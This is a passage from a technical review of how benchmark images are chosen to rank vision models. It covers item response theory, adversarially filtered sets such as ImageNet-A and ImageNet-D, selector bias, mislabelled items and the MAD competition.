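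Meding and colleagues argue that only the contested images could be responsible for differences between models. Apart from the complication of the single dissenter, this is right, and it's a good reason to set the other images aside. But it doesn't justify treating the fall in κ as a discovery about the models.

Testing held-out models would show how much of the fall in κ is an artefact of the selection. One group of models would be used to select the contested images, and two new models would then be run on those images and on a random sample of the same size. If the new pair's κ is also much lower on the contested images, those images divide models in general. If it stays near 0.7, the selection mostly reflected quirks of the first group.

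Even images that models disagree on may not rank them reliably. If every model had the same 50% chance of classifying an image correctly, their results would often differ, but the differences would not show which model is better. An image is useful for ranking only if stronger models classify it correctly more often than weaker ones.

### Item response theory

Item response theory estimates this relationship for each image. Its common two-parameter version gives the probability that a model answers correctly as:

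P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the image's difficulty and a is the image's discrimination. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and a model has a 50% chance of classifying an image correctly when the image's difficulty equals the model's ability. The larger a is, the more sharply this chance rises with ability around that point. A fitting program estimates θ, a and b together from the response matrix, using every model and not just the top and bottom 27%.

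The same formula shows how much an image reveals about a model's ability:

Information = a² × P × (1 − P)

If a is 2 and the model's ability equals the image's difficulty, P is 0.5 and the information is 4 × 0.25 = 1. If the model's ability is two units above the difficulty, P is about 0.98 and the information falls to about 0.07. The information is equally low for a model two units below the difficulty, which almost always fails.

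Information adds up across independent images, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. So 25 well-matched images give a standard error of 0.2, while reaching the same standard error with images two units too easy or too hard takes about 350.

Picking the images with the highest discrimination isn't always best. An image with discrimination a = 4 has an information of 4 at its own difficulty but less than 0.01 two units away, where an image with a = 1 still has about 0.1. A set of high-discrimination images can therefore separate today's models well but provide almost no information about a much stronger one.

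### Corruption as a control on difficulty

Corrupting an image can adjust its difficulty. Suppose that a clean photograph of a bus has a difficulty of −2, that each severity level of fog raises the difficulty by one unit, and that the image's discrimination stays at 2. The table shows how much each version reveals about two models, with abilities of 0 and 1.

| Version | Difficulty | Chance right, ability 0 | Information, ability 0 | Information, ability 1 |
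|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Severity 1 | −1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Severity 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Severity 3 | 1 | 12% | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Severity 4 | 2 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Severity 5 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The clean photograph is almost useless for testing the first model, fog at severity 2 is ideal, and fog at severity 5 is useless. Severity 3 is best for the stronger model. No single severity suits every model, and a photograph that is harder to classify when clean needs less fog.

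The same severity of a real corruption affects photographs differently, and heavy damage can remove the object altogether. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models' internal representations, leaves out ImageNet-C's severity 5 for this reason. Discrimination probably falls too when the object is lost, because a more able model then has no advantage.

The table also assumes that all the images test one kind of ability. If fog hurts one model much more than another of similar general ability, a foggy photograph doesn't have the same difficulty for both. It partly measures tolerance of fog, which may be what a developer wants to know, but a single ability score can't represent that tolerance properly.

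### Fitting the theory to ImageNet classifiers

In *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks*, Ramachandran, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) fitted item response models to 91 classifiers. They included partly trained versions because a pool of only the strongest models gives a poorer fit. The estimated abilities ranked the classifiers almost exactly as plain accuracy did, so the method was useful mainly for learning about the images.

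They then chose the ten images from the ImageNet validation set with the highest discrimination. The model ranking on those ten had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, which means that, without ties, the two rankings put about 92% of model pairs in the same order. The chosen images had difficulties close to the abilities of the models tested, as the information formula predicts.

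That result is striking for ten images, but probably optimistic. Ramachandran and colleagues seem to have checked the ranking on the same 91 models they used to choose the images, with no held-out models. The pool also covers an unusually wide range of ability because it includes partly trained networks, and telling a half-trained ResNet from a finished transformer is much easier than ranking two strong transformers. Counting right answers on ten images gives only 11 possible scores, so many of the 91 models would tie.

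Ramachandran and colleagues also studied ImageNet-C, using a version of the theory with a "guessing" parameter. This is the chance of success that remains even for a model of very low ability. Under frost, its median fell steadily with severity in some categories:

| Category | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardoon (a thistle-like plant) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Pizza | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
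| Leatherback turtle | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With 1,000 categories, a blind guess succeeds only 0.1% of the time, so these values mostly reflect how recognisable the object is rather than luck. A high floor makes an image less useful. At 0.82, even very weak models are right about four times in five, and the image gives about a tenth of the information it would give with no floor, measured where ability equals difficulty. For pizza, most of the fall in the floor came between severities 1 and 2, so a small amount of extra frost caused most of the increase in weak models' failures.

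Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a single ability is a weak point, since models can be good at different things. In their preliminary tests, versions with several abilities fitted the data better.

### Perceptual constancy in vision-language models

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the two-parameter version to 155 VLMs. Perceptual constancy means seeing an object's colour, size or shape as unchanged when the lighting, distance or viewing angle changes. One question shows a bridge by day and by night and asks whether its actual colour has changed. These are natural changes, not corruptions, but they pose a similar problem for the model.

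| Questions | Mean discrimination | Mean difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2.25 | −0.58 |
| Size | 1.59 | −0.72 |
| Shape | 1.33 | −1.27 |

Shape questions were the easiest and separated the models least sharply, while colour questions separated them best. The full set of 236 questions measured models of middling ability most precisely, with a standard error below 0.20 for abilities between about −1.2 and 1.1. The strongest model, o1, had an estimated ability of 1.7, so the set measured it less precisely.

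Some of the individual discrimination estimates look too high. One size question has a discrimination of 8.24, so its information peaks at 17. For a model at the right ability level, this question alone would supply two-thirds of the total information of 25 needed for a standard error of 0.20. With only 155 models, a value this extreme could easily come from a few lucky or unlucky answers.

Missing answers may also have affected the ranking. Eagle-X5-13B-Chat has an overall accuracy of 64%, but it scores 95% on colour, 90% on shape and 68% on size. An overall score can't be lower than all its parts unless the two calculations count different questions. The numbers fit if 37 questions had no recorded answer and the overall score counted them as wrong. The model's estimated ability is the third highest, above that of GPT-4o, which has an overall accuracy of 84%. A ranking by estimated ability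 can therefore depend on how researchers treat missing answers.

### Few models, and stronger ones

Estimating an image's difficulty takes many responses. In the simplest version of the theory, where discrimination is fixed at 1, the standard error of a difficulty estimate is at best about 2/√n for n models, unless prior assumptions narrow it. That is 0.58 for 12 models and 0.21 for 91. By comparison, *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) uses only school test questions with at least 200 student responses, and their average standard error is 0.06. Difficulty is harder to estimate when discrimination must be estimated too.

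*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that difficulty estimates from only 12 models stayed stable when each model was left out in turn and the rest were refitted. This shows that no single model dominates the estimates, but a different set of 12 could still give different estimates, because each refit shares 11 models with the original.

A more serious problem is that new models are often better than the old ones. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this on 70 language models in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They calculated each question's discrimination on the weaker models and again on the 14 best, held-out models. Questions that discriminated well among the weaker models often did not among the stronger ones. Some had become too easy, while others that every weaker model got wrong had become informative. The two sets of estimates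 agreed better when they split the models at random, so the gap in ability was the main cause.

Dropping up to 20% of the questions, starting with the least discriminating, modestly reduced the standard error for the held-out models but also shifted their estimated accuracy. Madaan and colleagues advise against using item analysis to understand variance in language-model scores.

They also tested published subsets of 100 questions that other researchers had chosen using item response theory. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with about 10,000 questions, the spread between training runs that differed only in their random seed rose from 0.2 points to more than 2. Much of that increase may come from having 100 times fewer questions, so a random 100 would be a fairer comparison. The Kendall correlation between model rankings on the subset and on the full benchmark fell as low as 0.76,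 so 12% of model pairs changed order. Reversals were more common among the better models.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports a similar problem on seven text benchmarks. All but one of the structured methods did worse than averaging a random sample when they chose questions using the weakest 50% or 70% of models and were tested on the top 30%. The exception did poorly when the new models resembled the old ones.

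Unlike a fixed text question, a corrupted image can become informative again after stronger models start getting it right, because a developer can increase the corruption, for example by adding more fog to a photograph of a bus. But the extra fog may also change which ability the photograph tests, so the new version needs its own check on held-out models.

### Negative discrimination and wrong labels

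An item's estimated discrimination is sometimes negative, which means the chance of a right answer falls as ability rises. *β³-IRT* (2019) reports that in small artificial datasets, most such items were mislabelled, and that no item had negative discrimination when all the labels were correct. Finding wrong labels this way requires the classifiers' training data to be mostly correctly labelled, because wrong training labels would also distort the ability estimates.

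If the fitting procedure doesn't allow negative discrimination values, these items can look difficult instead. In the *β³-IRT* experiments, easy items with wrong labels looked very difficult when discrimination was fixed. Ramachandran and colleagues allowed only positive values, so a bus labelled "truck" might look like a hard image in their results. Meding and colleagues' impossible images could include some mislabelled ones, although they say that the pattern goes beyond label errors.

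Evidence from real benchmarks is mixed. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) cites earlier work that found a correlation between negative discrimination and annotation errors. Madaan and colleagues inspected questions with negative discrimination and saw no clear pattern on most of their benchmarks, though HellaSwag was a notable exception.

Wrong labels are one cause, but *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also found flagged items that had no stable single best answer. Corruption can create this problem even when the original label was correct. If fog completely hides a bus, the label is still "bus", but the picture shows only a road. A strong model that answers "road" gets no credit, while a weaker one that often guesses "bus" does. Reviewers need to look at the corrupted version, because the problem isn't visible in the original photograph.

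## ImageNet-A: images kept because a model failed on them

Estimating how well each image separates models takes responses from many models. Adversarial filtering needs only one model, which is run on a large pool of images so that only the ones it gets wrong are kept. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Natural Adversarial Examples* to build ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs.

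ImageNet-A contains only clear pictures, so it doesn't test degradation. But a developer could also select blurred or foggy images because a model failed on them, and this would affect model comparisons in the same way.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake, like calling a Persian cat a candle, rather than a minor one, like mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They then downloaded pictures from the wildlife site iNaturalist, the photo site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, relying on users' labels and tags. ImageNet's own test set had so few photographs that filtering would have left some categories empty.

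The selection had four steps:

1. Two ResNet-50 classifiers looked at ten crops of each picture. A single correct answer on any crop removed the picture.
2. A picture also went if either classifier gave the correct category more than 15% confidence.
3. No confusion between two categories could appear more than 15 times, because a few, such as Persian cat and lynx, would otherwise have dominated.
4. Graduate students picked clear pictures that showed only one of the categories.

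For dragonflies, the first two steps cut the number of photographs from 81,413 to 8,925, the third cut it to 1,452, and the fourth to 80. That is about one in a thousand, although the students could have picked hundreds more with more time. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students would classify about 90% of the final set correctly.

Both selectors were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, and they differed only in how they handled the 200 categories. One had extra training on those categories, while the other used the 200 relevant outputs of its usual 1,000.

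### Scores then and now

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs from these 200 categories right. Their scores on ImageNet-A were far lower. These come from a later version of the paper, which includes models from 2020:

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Images right, of 7,500 |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% | 133 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% | 162 |
| ResNet-50, a new training run | 2.17% | 163 |
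| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 2.95% | 221 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 454 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on about 14 million images | 11.41% | 856 |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% | 1,680 |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% | 2,115 |

Methods that help with simulated image corruption did little on ImageNet-A. Training on artistically restyled photographs, which greatly improves results on corrupted images, added only 0.13 percentage points of accuracy. AugMix, which trains on blends of altered images, reached 3.8% accuracy. Even training a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A produced no clear improvement on the other 20%.

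Recent models do much better. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduces an image encoder that was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and averages 86.6% over six ImageNet-style test sets, including ImageNet-A. That average limits how low its ImageNet-A score can be. A development version scored 83.7%, 79.0% and 87.5% on three of the other sets. If the final version scores similarly on those three, it must get at least roughly two-thirds of ImageNet-A right, even if its scores on the remaining two sets are perfect.

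ImageNet-A can still distinguish versions of such an encoder. Further training on captioned videos raised accuracy by 1.6 points on ImageNet-A but by at most 0.5 on standard ImageNet. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) still lists the set among its tests.

### Two equal models, one selector

Suppose models A and B each get 800 of 1,000 images right, and a developer keeps only the 200 that A got wrong. A scores 0% on those 200 images. B scores 80% on them if its errors are independent of A's, but only 50% if it shares half of A's errors.

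The two models are equally accurate, so the gap of 50 or 80 points comes only from selecting images that A got wrong. If the images had been selected because B got them wrong, B would have scored 0% and A would have scored 50% or 80%.

Error consistency (κ), the measure of whether two models succeed and fail on the same images, makes this exact. For two models with the same accuracy p:

B's score on A's failures = p × (1 − κ)

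If the two models' errors are independent, κ is 0 and B scores 80%. If they share half their errors, κ is 0.375 and B scores 50%. At a κ of 0.7, the typical value that Meding and colleagues found between networks on ImageNet, B would score 24%. The filtered set therefore ranks equally accurate models by how little their errors overlap with the selector's.

The filtered set can still misrank the other models when A is left out of the ranking. Suppose model C is 70% accurate and its errors are independent of A's, so it scores 70% on A's failures. Model D is 90% accurate, but 80 of its 100 errors are on images that A also got wrong. D therefore gets 120 of A's 200 failures right and scores 60%. The filtered set ranks C above D, although D is 20 points more accurate on the full pool.

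How far this happens on ImageNet-A is unclear. The selectors score about zero by construction, but the ResNet-50 in the table came from a new training run, so it is a relative of the selectors. It tied with DenseNet-121, which has a different design and similar accuracy on clean images. It also got 58 fewer images right than VGG-19 with batch normalization, despite making fewer errors on clean ImageNet images. That gap is at most a mild sign of bias against the selectors' relatives, since VGG-19 might be better at this kind of picture.

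### Hard is not the same as discriminative

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, report that two classifiers, VGG16BN and ResNet34, give the same wrong answer on 3,149 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 images (42%). Those images don't distinguish the two models, though a developer might well want a test that does, because their accuracy on standard ImageNet is nearly identical.

Most of the remaining images don't help either. Hendrycks and colleagues report accuracies of 2.63% for plain VGG16 and 1.87% for ResNet-34, so at least one of them is right on at most about 340 images. If VGG16BN does about as well as plain VGG16, then VGG16BN and ResNet-34 give different wrong answers on about 4,000 images, which affect a comparison of accuracy no more than the 3,149 do. Wang and colleagues' own method, the MAD competition, instead selects images on which two models disagree strongly.

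The error rates of AlexNet and ResNet-50 differ by nearly 20 points on clean ImageNet photographs but by only 0.4 points, or 30 images, on ImageNet-A.

Item response theory explains why ImageNet-A became more useful as models improved. An image is most informative about a model that has an even chance of getting it right. If all the images were equally difficult, each would provide about 8% of the maximum information about ResNet-50 and about 81% about DeiT-base. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest images, so their set was better suited to later models than to the ones they started with.

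### ImageNet-D: four selectors and generated images

Keeping only images that several models get wrong can make a test set less dependent on any single model used to select them. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this with images that Stable Diffusion generated from text prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". The prompts combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials.

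One version of CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, got about 94% of the generated images right. Zhang and colleagues kept an image only if three versions of CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 all failed on it. They then asked 679 online workers to check whether the main object was recognisable or could serve the same purpose as the labelled one. This left 4,835 images, most with unusual backgrounds.

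To test whether the failures carried over to other models, three models that took no part in the selection were run on sets built with one to eight selector models. Their accuracy fell as selectors were added, but more slowly after the fourth. On the final set, standard classifiers such as ResNet-101 and ViT-L/16 scored between 8% and 13%, and held-out CLIP models scored about 22%.

Other CLIP models did better than the standard classifiers, even though selector bias should have hurt them most because three of the four selectors were CLIP models. CLIP's general advantage on objects in unfamiliar settings probably outweighed any such bias, since CLIP also leads on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints.

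Zhang and colleagues also ran the four selectors on ordinary ImageNet photographs and kept their shared failures. This gives a useful comparison:

| Held-out model | All ImageNet photographs | Shared failures from ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVa | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

Filtering ordinary photographs lowered accuracy more than ImageNet-D did, so the low scores on ImageNet-D are weak evidence that generated images expose special weaknesses in models. Most of the difficulty comes from the selection, because CLIP classified almost all of the generated images correctly before filtering.

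The scores of LLaVa and MiniGPT-4, both VLMs, are not comparable with CLIP's because they only had to choose between the correct category and one wrong category. Guessing would give 50%, so LLaVa's 49.65% on ImageNet-D is no better than chance. The wrong option was the incorrect category to which CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the selectors, assigned the highest confidence. LLaVa uses the same CLIP model to process images, so it is not fully independent of the selection. This may be why it scored below 50% on the shared failures from ImageNet, choosing CLIP's wrong answer more often than the right one. But LLaVa-1.5, which also uses one of the CLIP selectors, reached 71.95% on ImageNet-D, so sharing a selector's vision component doesn't always make a model repeat its mistakes.

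In the ImageNet-D paper, four training methods lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, the best of them from 81.7% to 70.3%, but none improved its accuracy on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet-C doesn't accurately represent real robustness, which goes too far. ImageNet-D was made partly from images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and all five versions of the model scored only between 8.8% and 10.2% on it, so real differences between them could be hard to see. A change of background is also a different problem from noise or blur, so a method can help with one and not the other.

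### Small ensembles as selectors

Running large models on millions of images is expensive. Albiero, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models*, tested whether cheap models could find images that are hard for large ones. They trained ResNet-50 three times on ImageNet, with a different random seed each time, and used the three copies to give every image a confusion score:

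1. Average the probabilities that the three copies assign to each category.
2. Calculate the entropy of that average, −Σ p log p, which is 0 if all the probability is on one category and grows as it spreads over more.
3. Repeat for each pass through the training data and average the results.

Some scores are above 7, which is possible with 1,000 categories only if the logarithms are base 2. On that scale, an even split between "bus" and "truck" has an entropy of 1, and an even spread over 32 categories has an entropy of 5. No step uses the correct label, so the method also works on unlabelled images.

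The confusion score did identify difficult images. A normally trained ResNet-50 misclassified 81.9% of images with a score of 5 or more, against 25% of the others. Albiero and colleagues then tested 18 public models from three families, and all made more errors as the score rose. ResNet-50 and the larger ResNet-152 agreed closely on which images were confusing. Agreement with RegNet, a model from another family, was somewhat lower but still strong, so part of the score reflects the ResNet design.

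Using three seeds reduces the influence of luck in a single training run, but it doesn't remove this dependence on the design. An ensemble of three different designs would be a better safeguard. Bench-C, a later test set for VLMs, uses three small selectors.

The score also misses some failures. If all three copies classify a bus as a truck with high confidence, the entropy is close to zero and the image is scored as easy. Adversarial filtering would keep that image, provided it had the correct label. The score can also be high for an image that the copies classify correctly but with low confidence.

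Albiero and colleagues compared error rates at different scores and found that larger models made fewer errors than smaller ones across the range. The most confusing images can therefore rank models in a sensible order, but so can easier ones. They did not test whether a set of confusing images ranks models more reliably than a random set of the same size, which is the comparison that matters for choosing images.

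### Are filtered sets fair to the selector's relatives?

The most direct evidence on fairness comes from language tests. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 language models to select examples from four datasets. Two datasets tested whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and two were multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning.

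Phang and colleagues filtered the questions with an algorithm called AFLite. It trains many simple classifiers on a selector's internal representation of the questions, discards the questions that enough of them answer correctly, and repeats this on the rest. They then tested all 18 models on each filtered set. They trained these models for the task separately from the selectors, so the model that matched a set's selector had the same pretraining but was not the same trained model.

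Stronger selectors generally produced harder sets. On MNLI, one of the sentence tests, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest selector.

The ranking of the models also changed with the selector. Almost every model dropped several places when the selector shared its pretraining, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. This is the same bias as in the example of models A and B, but it affects models that share the selector's pretraining as well as the selector itself.

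Some of the instability may come from chance rather than bias. On the hardest versions of the two sentence tests, all 18 models scored between 35% and 45%, only slightly above chance, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Luck doesn't explain the drops under a model's own selector, though, because it would have moved some models up as well.

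They found a similar pattern in ANLI, a test for which people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds, and it scored clearly below chance on those questions, while most models scored at about chance. Only two of the models they tested had served as targets in such datasets, so this is weaker evidence than the filtering experiments.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend ImageNet-A by arguing that its images expose weaknesses that models share. The low scores support this argument. DenseNet-121 scored 2% on ImageNet-A, but would have scored around 90% if its errors had been independent of those of the models used to select the images. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that filtered questions in language tests don't reliably transfer even to weaker models, so Phang and colleagues' results may not carry over fully to images.

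This defence shows that the images are hard for many models, but not that they rank those models fairly. Models A and B can share most of their errors and still score very differently on the images A got wrong. The weaknesses were also less universal than they first looked, since DeiT-base, trained only on ImageNet images, got more than a quarter of the test images right. A fair ranking would need an experiment like Phang and colleagues', with several image classifiers each used in turn to select test images from the same pool of photographs.

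### Wrong labels and invisible objects

Keeping the images a model fails on also keeps mislabelled images. Suppose a pool of 10,000 images includes 100 with wrong labels, and the selector correctly identifies what is in all 100, so each counts as a failure. If it makes errors on 10% of the other images, the filter keeps 990 real failures and 100 wrong labels, so 9% of the set is mislabelled. A better selector with an error rate of 2% leaves only 198 real failures, and the share of wrong labels rises to 34%.

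Phang and colleagues found a pattern that fits this: on the two datasets with five human labels per question, stronger selectors left more questions on which people disagreed. Some of these questions may be mislabelled, and others ambiguous or difficult. Using several selectors would not solve this problem, because the pattern appeared with every selector they tried. For this reason, the last of the four steps used to build ImageNet-A is a check by people, which took graduate students several months.

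On degraded images, the filter would also keep more images with the corruptions that hide the most. ImageNet-C has equal numbers of brightened images and images with impulse noise, but keeping only those that AlexNet got wrong would leave 1.6 noisy images for every brightened one. Many of the extra noisy images may show nothing a person could recognise.

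## The MAD competition: images on which two models disagree most

A test set built from one model's failures is unfair to that model, as ImageNet-A is to the ResNet-50 classifiers used to select its images. A fairer approach is to run two models on a large pool of images, find the images on which their answers differ most, and ask people which answer is right. Wang and colleagues developed this approach into a method for ranking models, the maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition.

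### Looking for counterexamples

The MAD competition comes from research on human vision, where MAD originally stood for "maximum differentiation". Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, compared formulas that predict what people see, such as how damaged a picture looks. Even thousands of test pictures are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so a formula can pass a large test and still be wrong on other pictures. Wang and Simoncelli therefore proposed searching for the pictures most likely to prove a formula wrong.

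The simplest example compares two formulas for the contrast between a square and its darker background. One takes the difference in brightness, and the other divides that difference by the background's brightness. Suppose one square has a brightness of 20 on a background of 10, and another has 110 on a background of 100. The difference is 10 in both cases, but the ratio is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. If people see clearly different contrast in the two pictures, the difference formula is wrong. The reverse test keeps the ratio fixed and changes the difference.

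Wang and Simoncelli then compared two measures of image damage. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between the pixels of the damaged picture and the original, while the structural similarity index compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Starting from a noisy photograph, a program searched for the best and worst pictures by one measure while holding the other constant. Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 such pairs. At medium and high noise levels, they could tell which picture was better much more reliably when the squared error was equal than when the structural similarity was equal. Structural similarity therefore did better, although both measures failed on some pictures. Wang and Simoncelli point out that passing such a test doesn't prove a model correct.

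### The procedure for classifiers

A classifier names a category instead of measuring a quantity, and Wang and colleagues searched existing photographs instead of creating new ones. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run every classifier on a large pool of unlabelled photographs.
2. For each pair of classifiers, drop the photographs on which either has less than 80% confidence in its answer.
3. Rank the rest by how far apart the two answers are in meaning and keep the top 30, limiting how often the same predicted category can appear.
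4. Ask people two yes-or-no questions about each photograph: does it contain what the first classifier named, and does it contain what the second named?
5. Calculate both classifiers' accuracy on the 30 photographs, and combine the results from all pairs into one ranking.

The distance in step 3 comes from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. Wang and colleagues add up the weights of the links on the shortest path between two categories, and a link's weight halves with each level down the hierarchy. The distance between a fountain and a church is 0.0859, while the distance between two water birds, a drake and an American coot, is 0.0037.

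People answer the two questions in step 4 instead of choosing among 1,000 categories. If both answers are no, the labelling stops and the correct category remains unknown.

To rank the classifiers, Wang and colleagues take each pair and divide one classifier's accuracy on the pair's 30 photographs by the other's. Each classifier's final score is proportional to the sum of its ratios, with each ratio multiplied by the opponent's score, so the same ratio counts for more against a strong opponent. The scores form the principal eigenvector of the matrix of ratios.

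This ratio depends on ties as well as wins. Suppose only the first classifier is right on 12 photographs and only the second is right on 4. If both are wrong on the remaining 14, the ratio is 12/4, or 3. If both are right on 10 of those 14, the ratio falls to 22/14, or about 1.6. McNemar's test would give the same result in both cases.

The number of labels doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so a larger pool adds only computation. Adding a twelfth classifier to a competition of 11 takes at most 330 new labelled photographs, 30 for each opponent.

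### Eleven classifiers and 1,650 labels

Wang and colleagues collected 168,000 Flickr photographs uploaded after 2013, using the same 200 categories as ImageNet-A. From these, they chose 30 for each of the 55 possible pairs of eleven classifiers, 1,650 in total. Five graduate students labelled the chosen photographs and settled disagreements by majority vote.

| Outcome | Share of photographs | Average per pair, of 30 |
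|---|---|---|
| Only one classifier right | 53.5% | 16 |
| Both right | 32.9% | 10 |
| Neither right | 13.6% | 4 |

Both models can be right because a photograph may show two things, such as guacamole and the mortar that holds it. Nearly half of the labels therefore didn't separate the pair of models they were collected for. Restricting the pool to photographs of a single object would reduce that share.

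The final ranking was close to the ranking by ImageNet accuracy:

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy rank | MAD rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL-ResNeXt101 | 85.44% | 1 | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.48% | 2 | 1 |
| PNASNet-5-Large | 82.74% | 3 | 7 |
| NASNet-A-Large | 82.51% | 4 | 4 |
| SENet154 | 81.30% | 5 | 3 |
| WRN101-2 | 78.85% | 6 | 6 |
| SE-ResNet-101 | 78.40% | 7 | 5 |
| ResNeXt101 | 78.19% | 8 | 8 |
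| ResNet101 | 77.37% | 9 | 10 |
| VGG16BN | 73.36% | 10 | 9 |
| ResNet34 | 73.31% | 11 | 11 |

Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89, although the ranks in their table give 0.87. Eight of the 55 model pairs changed order, four of them because PNASNet fell from third to seventh. VGG16BN passed ResNet101 despite being 4 points less accurate on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues treat these changes as clues about design, suggesting, for example, that VGG-like networks may cope better with hard images than networks with ResNet's shortcut connections. That is a lot to conclude from so few models. The experiment also changed both the source of the photographs and the way of choosing them. Labelling a random sample of the Flickr pool would have shown whether VGG16BN is better on Flickr photographs in general or only on the selected ones.

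### How firm is one pairwise result?

A single pair of classifiers has about 16 photographs on which one beats the other. If those split 12 to 4, the exact two-sided p-value is about 0.08, meaning two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. The split must be at least 13 to 3 to fall below the usual 5% threshold. Even a classifier that wins 70% of such photographs in the long run would reach 13 wins out of 16 only about a quarter of the time.

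Pooling helps because each classifier has ten opponents and therefore about 160 photographs with one winner. Winning 96 of them and losing 64 gives a p-value of about 0.01, whereas the same 60% win rate in a single pair would mean little. The ranking also uses indirect evidence. If ResNet34 often beats one model and usually loses to another, the second model is probably better than the first.

These figures understate the uncertainty because the 160 photographs aren't independent. If one classifier confidently labels a manhole cover as a clock, the same photograph can appear in its contests with several opponents and count as a loss in each.

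Wang and colleagues checked whether the ranking was stable by using fewer photographs per pair. With more than 15, the ranking had a correlation above 0.90 with the ranking from all 30. But some agreement is expected, because the smaller sets are subsets of the 30. Repeating the competition on a new pool of photographs would be a better test.

### Confident disagreements are unusual errors

The 30 photographs selected for each pair of classifiers make up about one in 5,600 of the pool, and they differ from typical mistakes. The confidence threshold removes low-confidence errors. The WordNet distance excludes confusions between similar categories, such as two water birds, and mistakes that both classifiers make are never selected.

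This can reverse a ranking. Suppose model E makes 1,000 errors on a pool of photographs, and 10 of them are confident and far-fetched, like calling a bus a watermelon. Model F makes 600 errors, but 20 are of this kind. If each model is confidently right where the other makes its far-fetched errors, the competition selects those 30 photographs and E wins by 20 to 10. F is more accurate overall, but E's win may be the right result for a developer who cares most about absurd mistakes.

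Confidence also differs between models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Two classifiers could give identical answers but different confidence scores, and the 80% threshold would then select different photographs for each. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their use of confidence is "not perfectly grounded".

They also say that the competition measures models only relative to each other. Each pair of models contributes 30 photographs whether it disagrees on 100 images in the pool or on 50,000, so the ranking can't show any model's error rate or even how much two models differ in accuracy.

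Labeling a random sample of the disagreements would show roughly how far apart the two models are in accuracy. Suppose they give different answers on 12% of a pool, and people label 200 of those images at random. If the first model is right on 90, the second on 60 and neither on 50, the estimated gap in accuracy is 0.12 × (90 − 60)/200, or 1.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.7. A random sample may miss the most dramatic counterexamples, but the estimate applies to the whole pool. It doesn't give either model's own accuracy, because both could be wrong on many of the images where they agree.

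### Running the competition on degraded images

Many of the photographs in the 2020 competition were hard for reasons that matter in everyday use. The selected pictures of manhole covers, for instance, included some in which the cover was partly hidden, shaded or unevenly lit. But the images weren't selected for degradation, and there are no separate results for degraded images.

One way to focus on degradation is to fill the pool with naturally degraded photographs, such as dashcam pictures taken in rain. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing self-driving cars' vision systems in real weather and lighting, but they did not try it. *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Yan, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to ten models that label every pixel. Needing fewer labeled images matters even more for this task, because outlining an object can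 take ten times as long as drawing a box around it. The paper's image pool came from the web in general, not specifically from photographs taken in bad conditions.

The alternative is to corrupt clean photographs and keep the copies on which two models disagree. If the originals have labels, the copies can use the same ones, and people only need to check that the object is still visible. *Group MAD Competition?* uses such a pool, with 94,880 distorted copies of 4,744 photographs, or 20 copies each. But it selects pairs of images on which measures of image quality disagree, so it doesn't show how well the approach works for classifiers.

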